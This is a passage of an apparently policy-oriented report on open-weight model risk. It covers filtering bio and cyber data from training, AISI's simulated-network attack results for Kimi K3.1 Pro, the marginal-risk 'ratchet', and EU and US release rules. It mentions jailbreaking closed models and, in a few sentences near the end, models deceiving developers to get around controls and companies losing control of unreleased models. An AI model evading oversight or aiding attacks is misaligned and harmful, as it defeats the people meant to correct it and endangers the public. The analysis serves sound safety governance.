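O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little if an attacker can look the information up. That may be true of a single fact in an abstract, but it is less convincing for a long project, because novices often can't use what they find. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models far outperformed those with only the internet, even though both groups presumably had online access to much of the relevant science.

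The result may not carry over to the largest models. O'Brien and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion parameters, several hundred times fewer than Kimi K3, and could not hold a conversation or work as agents. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology it had learned.

Removing only some of the biology text from a model's training data seems to do little to reduce its biology ability. OpenAI filtered the most hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other collections of biology text. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had learned from the full collections, and found no sign that gpt-oss was worse at biology. Half of a large biology collection probably still covers most of the subject.

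### What Moonshot's cut was worth

Moonshot applied the idea to hacking, in a model that competes with the best closed ones. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and published the weights in November. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, explains that Moonshot took cybersecurity material out of both the training text and the exercises it used for reinforcement learning. The company wanted to avoid extending what openly available models could do in a cyberattack. It reported these scores on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

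| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| V4.1-Flash, an open model from the rival company DeepSeek | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro would have improved on K3 by 57.2 percentage points without the cuts, and they reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

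The cuts may be easier to judge as a delay. K3.1 Pro came out 14 weeks after K3. If Moonshot's models improved steadily over that time, the cuts would have set them back by a little over two weeks when improvement is measured in percentage points, or about four weeks when it is measured by the odds of solving a task. Both estimates are crude because they come from two models and one company's test. But a safeguard that delays attackers by a few weeks is worth very little on weights that will be available for years.

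An attacker might also be able to reverse the cuts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training. Moonshot could leave hacking out of that additional training, but this would not remove what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues got their durable result by filtering the data from the start of training, so it is weak evidence about cuts made this late. The 81% figure describes the model as Moonshot delivered it. For an open release, it matters more how close to 90.5%, or how far past it, someone could bring the model with further training. OpenAI had tried to answer the same kind of question for gpt-oss.

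Filtering probably also works less well for hacking than for biology. Knowledge of a particular pathogen comes from a small set of documents that a developer can find and remove. Much of hacking is reading code, using tools, keeping track of a long plan and recovering from mistakes, and Moonshot was training K3.1 Pro to do all of these better. gpt-oss had failed at hacking mostly because it lacked those general skills. A model that acquires them will become a better hacker even if its developer removes every example of an attack from the training data.

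### Outside tests and the lead of closed models

Outside testers had found that the previous model, Kimi K3, was well short of the frontier. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), in a joint study with AISI, had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, whereas the best models did so about 20 times. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular reported that K3 solved none of the challenges in the company's harder set.

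K3.1 Pro did far better. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones. K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted partners in June. AISI called K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach that level. On a network with real-time antivirus software, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network.

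Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the two models could differ considerably on that network. The similar results on the other networks make the comparison more convincing. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the price at about $42 per successful attack.

AISI tested K3.1 Pro as released, through an online service, and Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off. K3.1 Pro refused nothing, so its safeguards were no obstacle in these tests. But AISI did not train K3.1 Pro further for hacking, so the result is a lower bound on what an attacker could do with the weights.

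The result also casts doubt on whether Moonshot achieved its aim. On Moonshot's own test, the cuts had kept K3.1 Pro behind an existing open model, but on AISI's test it reached a level no earlier open model had. Both results can be right, because Moonshot tested whether the model could exploit a single flaw, while AISI tested whether it could link dozens of steps into an attack on a network. A developer that judges its filtering by a single test of exploiting flaws can easily miss an increase in the ability to carry out these longer attacks.

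AISI uses such comparisons to estimate how far open models trail closed ones in hacking:

| Open model | Closed models with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leading open models of January to September 2025 | Various | 6 to 10 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

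In December AISI judged that the gap had broadly held since the summer. This roughly limits what trusted access can achieve. Defenders who got Mythos 5 in June had about five months to find and fix flaws before anyone could download a model that did as well on these tests. On this measure, another company caught up with Mythos slightly earlier than Anthropic had predicted in June, and published the weights.

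AISI warns against applying its July estimate to other fields. If the gap in biology were similar, open models would have reached the level of Claude Opus 4 between about September 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 could help with biological weapons. A worst-case test of a current open model, like the one OpenAI ran in 2025, would be much better evidence than this extrapolation.

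### Marginal risk and the ratchet

Both OpenAI and Moonshot also appealed to marginal risk, arguing that withholding a model protects nobody if a comparable open model is already on thousands of computers. Wallace and colleagues gave this argument more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because OpenAI could do so little to intervene after release. On most of the biology tests, they found another open model that scored at or near the level gpt-oss reached without its browser. They had trained only gpt-oss as an attacker would, so they probably underestimated the other models and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

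The argument is sound for a single decision if the comparison is fair, but the developer usually chooses the comparison. On Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro's success rate was 47.7 percentage points higher than Kimi K3's and 4.7 points lower than that of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Moonshot could say that it had not extended the limits of open models, but only because DeepSeek already had.

Closed models are a more doubtful comparison. Wallace and colleagues used o3 without refusals to represent what attackers could get by jailbreaking a closed model. That was reasonable in 2025, but by July 2026 the safeguards on some closed models were hard to defeat, as FAR.AI's tests showed. Attackers can't use a closed model's help if they can't get past its safeguards, so the better those safeguards become, the more danger an open release of equal ability adds.

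The main objection to marginal reasoning is that each release can be used to justify a more capable one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers consider a release harmless if the model scores no more than 5 points above the best existing open model, that models become dangerous at 60 points, and that the best open model now scores 40. Five releases could take the score to 44, 48, 52, 56 and then 60. Each would pass the test, but the last would be a dangerous model that anyone could download. In OpenAI's own argument, Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could reach high or critical levels without any clear jump, and said developers should also consider absolute risk.

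The ratchet can also operate without small steps. Suppose two companies are each about to publish a model that would cause ten deaths a year (again an invented figure). Each can truthfully say that its release adds no risk, because the other model will be available anyway. If both go ahead, ten people a year die, even though neither release had a marginal risk above zero. In practice, the least cautious developer sets the baseline for all the others.

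Releasing a model's weights can also affect closed models. Under Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, some jailbreaks of Mythos 5 would deserve a lower rating now that K3.1 Pro is available, even though the help they unlock is as dangerous as before.

An absolute limit would stop the ratchet, but if one company adopts a limit alone, its rivals may already have exceeded that limit. The company would then lose customers without making anyone safer. Marginal reasoning is therefore hard to fault as advice to one company, even though it is dangerous as a rule for all of them. Only something that binds every company, such as a law or an agreement, could solve this problem.

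Because a release is permanent, much also depends on whether the developer is right that a rival would publish a similar model anyway. If the rival would have done so within five months, a reckless release brings the harm forward by at most five months. If the developer is wrong, perhaps because the rival was waiting to see what others did, the harm lasts for as long as the model is useful to attackers. A company that makes the same mistake with a closed model can withdraw it.

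### What openness gives in return

Defenders of open weights argue that the benefits of release should be weighed against the marginal risk. Moonshot argues that open models improve security by letting more organisations check their own software. This is a serious point, since Anthropic had given Mythos to only a tiny fraction of the defenders it thought would need such tools. Price also limits who can use them. In July, AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A small charity or a volunteer who maintains a software library might be able to afford only the cheaper models, but the same might be true of a criminal.

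The permanence that makes a mistake so serious also benefits honest users. AISI points out that nobody can change or withdraw an open model that users depend on, and that users can run it without sending private data to its developer. Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 during the June suspension, which could not have happened with a downloaded model.

Open weights also support safety research, including some of AISI's own. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study how removing data affects a model. They also argue that open models spread power more widely, which matters if a few companies and governments would otherwise decide who may use the best AI.

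How much these benefits offset the danger depends on the field. In computer security, defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. This helps a large company with a security team more than a hospital that takes months to install updates. Anthropic's partners were also already finding flaws faster than people could fix them. The balance is worse in biology, because a model that helps someone make a dangerous virus doesn't give the public a quick way to become immune to it.

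Biology is also the area where developers could most easily reduce some of the danger of openness while keeping its benefits. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lost knowledge related to biological weapons but no measurable general ability, so most users would hardly notice the difference. Some virologists would, but they could use a closed model under trusted access. The case for openness therefore does little to justify publishing a strong model without such filtering. Developers have no comparable option for hacking yet, since K3.1 Pro could still break into a defended network after Moonshot removed the material on cyberattacks.

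## EU and US rules for models whose dangerous capabilities cannot be excluded

European and American laws enacted by December 2026 mostly let each developer set its own limit on risk. The European Union expects developers of the most capable models to keep risks acceptable and to explain their reasoning to a regulator. California requires them to publish a safety policy and follow it, and New York and Illinois will require much the same from January 2027. Three proposals in the US Congress would let the government block a release.

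The EU and US rules differ most in who bears the burden of proof. This matters when a developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, because its evidence is then inconclusive almost by definition. With such evidence, the developer cannot release the model if it has to prove that the model is safe, but it can if the government has to prove that the model is dangerous.

### The European Union's acceptance process

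The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act exempts many open-source models from some of its paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. The Act sets no level of risk at which a developer has to stop.

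The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts including Bengio wrote. The Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. But a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way. For each of the main risks, including biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, a signatory works through four steps:

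1. It defines risk tiers in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company also describes the protections it would need at each tier.
2. It estimates the risk, using tests of the model and other evidence.
3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for later gains in capability, for weak testing and for safeguards that people might get around.
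4. It goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards, restricts the release or withholds the model, and assesses the risk again.

A model can therefore reach a dangerous tier and still go on sale if its safeguards compensate for the danger. This suits a developer whose inability argument has failed. The first step is harder to satisfy, because a developer whose model gets the top score on every test has no measurement showing that the model hasn't reached a higher tier. The developer would need a harder test, or expert judgement of the kind Anthropic used for its CB-2 threshold.

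The Code does not specify the size of the safety margin, and a small difference in it can decide whether a model passes. In Anthropic's planning trial, Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 2.53, and the threshold for ruling out the capability was 2.8. The model would pass with a 5% margin, which lowers the threshold to 2.66, but fail with a 10% margin, which lowers it to 2.52.

The company sends its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office in a model report before it puts the model on the market, as the law firm BCLP notes. The report must justify the finding that the risk is acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which are much like the defeaters in a safety case. The company must also update the report if something seriously undermines the justification, such as discovering that a classifier had been switched off for some users. The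 company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to agree before releasing the model.

A signatory can skip some of the work, including outside evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on suitable quick benchmarks, and the company must know of no difference likely to raise the risk. The first condition should prevent companies from using this exemption for a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last. But it works badly with saturated tests. If both models score 100%, the new one meets the condition even if it is far more dangerous. Only the second condition can then block the exemption, and it depends on what the company knows and admits.

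Under the Code, safeguards for open-weight models should withstand attack, including further training by attackers, and suit the way the company releases the model. The company's own classifiers couldn't meet that standard, but data filtering like that of O'Brien and colleagues might. The Code includes recalling a model among its remedies when a risk turns out to be unacceptable, but published weights can't be recalled.

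The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand information, run its own tests on a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the EU market before August 2, 2025, such as Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but the proposal did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

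### California, New York and Illinois

None of the three states forbids releasing a model at a given level of risk. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its main duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four duties: publishing a safety framework, publishing a report before releasing each new model, sending risk assessments to the state's emergency services office, and reporting critical safety incidents.

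The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it applies. The developer must also follow the framework, so a promise not to release a model above some threshold becomes legally binding. But the developer chooses the threshold and can change it. It has 30 days to publish a changed framework and its reasons, so it could in principle loosen a threshold, release a model and justify the change some weeks later. Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 would be lawful under this rule if the company published and explained it.

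New York almost barred large developers from releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 included this ban, but the governor negotiated an amendment, which became law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the earlier article with transparency and reporting duties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final Act also dropped third-party audits but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. California generally allows 15 days for such reports.

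Illinois's SB 315 restored the audits. From January 1, 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, and the law otherwise generally tracks the other two, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor checks compliance with the Act's framework requirements. An audit could therefore expose a developer that breaks its own rules, but a developer could still pass by following weak ones. Haddon-Cave criticized the auditors of military safety cases for a similar failing.

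California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that is already public in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's model gives it too, which rules out one common form of the marginal-risk argument.

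Other parts of the definition leave out some dangerous uses. It covers expert-level help with biological and chemical weapons, but covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it may exclude a criminal who directs a model step by step through a break-in. A critical safety incident generally requires actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Anthropic's eleven months of unfiltered contractor conversations would probably not have counted, although they undermined the company's safety argument more than many small harms would have. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that a similar phrase in a federal law on cyber incidents still had no settled definition four years after Congress passed the law.

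California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, while the European maximum for a hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be $600 million. The California law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may matter more than the size of its penalties. A developer that publicly rules out a capability now needs reasonable grounds for doing so, though the law excuses statements made in good faith.

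### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main US federal proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December 2026.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would place the burden of proof on the developer. It would create a licensing system that requires approval before anyone releases an advanced model, so inconclusive evidence would normally prevent release. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the government could stop a release without such a law, but might not give reasons.

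Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it relies on independent organisations to check models. Without a standard to meet, a developer has less to prove, and the government would presumably have to show why it should stop a particular model. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July version let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or release if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

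Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, government evaluators inside the companies would test each model before staff or outsiders used it, and the model would have to meet government standards. The Commerce Secretary could also block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Whether the strongest models passed would depend largely on how officials wrote the standards. If a standard required developers to rule out help with biological weapons, these models would fail however good their safeguards were. Some might pass a standard that required safeguards to withstand a certain amount of expert attack.

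The draft is also the only one of the three that deals directly with automated AI research. Under it, CAISI could require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified amount of human oversight. Unlike rules about release, these limits would also cover models a company keeps for its own research.

Most of the SAFE Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. If recent trends in hacking continue, open-weight models would by then have matched several generations of today's closed models. Emergency orders would be available almost at once, but the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes them as a way to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". A model could easily fall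 outside that description even though its developer can't show that it is safe.

All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. An earlier draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden many of them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that this one feature made it do more harm than good.

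### One model under each set of rules

Imagine a model that tops every biology test and has strong filters. A large American company trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations, and early customers have used it for several months without any known misuse. The company wants to sell access to the public. The table treats every law and proposal as if it were fully in force:

| Rules | What the company would have to do | Who could say no |
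|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Find the risk acceptable with a safety margin, normally get outside evaluations, and send a report to the AI Office before release | The company, or the Commission if it steps in |
| California and New York | Follow its own framework and publish a summary of its risk assessment by the day of release | Only the company |
| Illinois | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | Only the company |
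| MONITOR Act | Pass independent checks and get approval | The federal regulator |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Undergo independent checks, with no federal safety standard to meet | The federal government, if it finds the model dangerous |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Let government evaluators test the model, and meet government standards | The Commerce Secretary |

In the three states, the company could lawfully release the model if its own framework treated strong filters as enough. It would have to publish its assessment truthfully, but officials couldn't stop the release just because they found the assessment unconvincing. In the EU, the company would have to account for jailbreaks in its safety margin, and a regulator could later reject its reasoning.

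The absence of known misuse would matter most under an emergency power. Officials will struggle to show an immediate danger, where that is required, if the filters seem to work and nobody has been hurt, even though a short period without known misuse is weak evidence about the risk of rare biological attacks. Emergency powers are better suited to cyberattacks, because smaller incidents usually precede large ones.

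If the company wanted to publish the weights, the result would change less than it should. Under the EU Code, its filters would count for little, and it would probably have to conclude that the risk was unacceptable. The state laws would let it publish unless its own framework prohibited this. They would not cover a company that trained an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) gives the same limit for the July version of that bill.

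### Disclosure or prior approval

Supporters of disclosure can argue that nobody yet knows what a good standard would be. By 2026, models had saturated the tests that developers relied on in 2024, so a law requiring those tests would now create useless work. Developers can update a published framework as fast as the models change. Disclosure also lets outsiders find mistakes. METR discovered the problem with Anthropic's staff survey because Anthropic had published its reasoning and answered METR's questions. A company that only had to satisfy an official in private might have less reason to publish anything.

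Blocking a useful model also does harm, as defenders found during the June suspension. Until recently, the US government worried more about this harm than about the risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how federal officials opposed states' attempts to regulate advanced models because they were concerned that regulation would discourage AI development.

Approval is worth its cost only if the reviewers can recognise a dangerous model. Suppose that a review delays a model at a cost *C*, that a dangerous release would cause harm *H*, and that the review catches a dangerous model with probability *d*. The delay is worthwhile if the chance *p* that the model is dangerous satisfies

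p > C / (d × H)

If, for illustration, the delay costs $5 billion and the harm $1 trillion, a review that catches half of dangerous models is worthwhile when *p* is above 1%. If the review catches only one in twenty, *p* must be above 10%. The case for review is strong for catastrophic harms even when danger is unlikely, but a regulator without good testers could lose most of the benefit.

The Institute for Security and Technology raises a related problem in its comments on *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal regulation. The blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but CAISI couldn't block them, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation was late. If CAISI could finish eight evaluations a year and companies had 20 models ready (both figures are invented), 12 would be released without a completed evaluation, whereas a licensing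 law would make them wait. A government that wants licensing therefore has to pay for enough skilled evaluators, or companies will have good reason to complain about delays.

Supporters of binding rules reply that publicity gives outsiders little power over a company that decides to go ahead. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), groups including Consumer Reports and FAR.AI asked for government-set standards and mandatory independent evaluations. They argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which the companies lost control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow.

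California lets a developer publish its report on the day of release. That may be early enough for a hosted model whose problems appear gradually, but it is too late for a model whose weights are published, and perhaps for one that can write a working exploit in half a day. The case for prior approval is strongest for these releases because a mistake is hard to undo.

Approval would also reduce competitive pressure, because a common standard would hold back a cautious company's rivals too. The state laws don't set a common standard, since each company follows its own framework. Britain's nuclear regulator sets the same upper limits for every operator, but none of the American laws or proposals is known to put a number on acceptable risk.

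External audits may begin before the debate is settled. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors, a year before Illinois will require them to do so. Audit and licence requirements would be hard to apply to a foreign company that publishes its weights, such as Moonshot, but Congress could stop American businesses from hosting its models.
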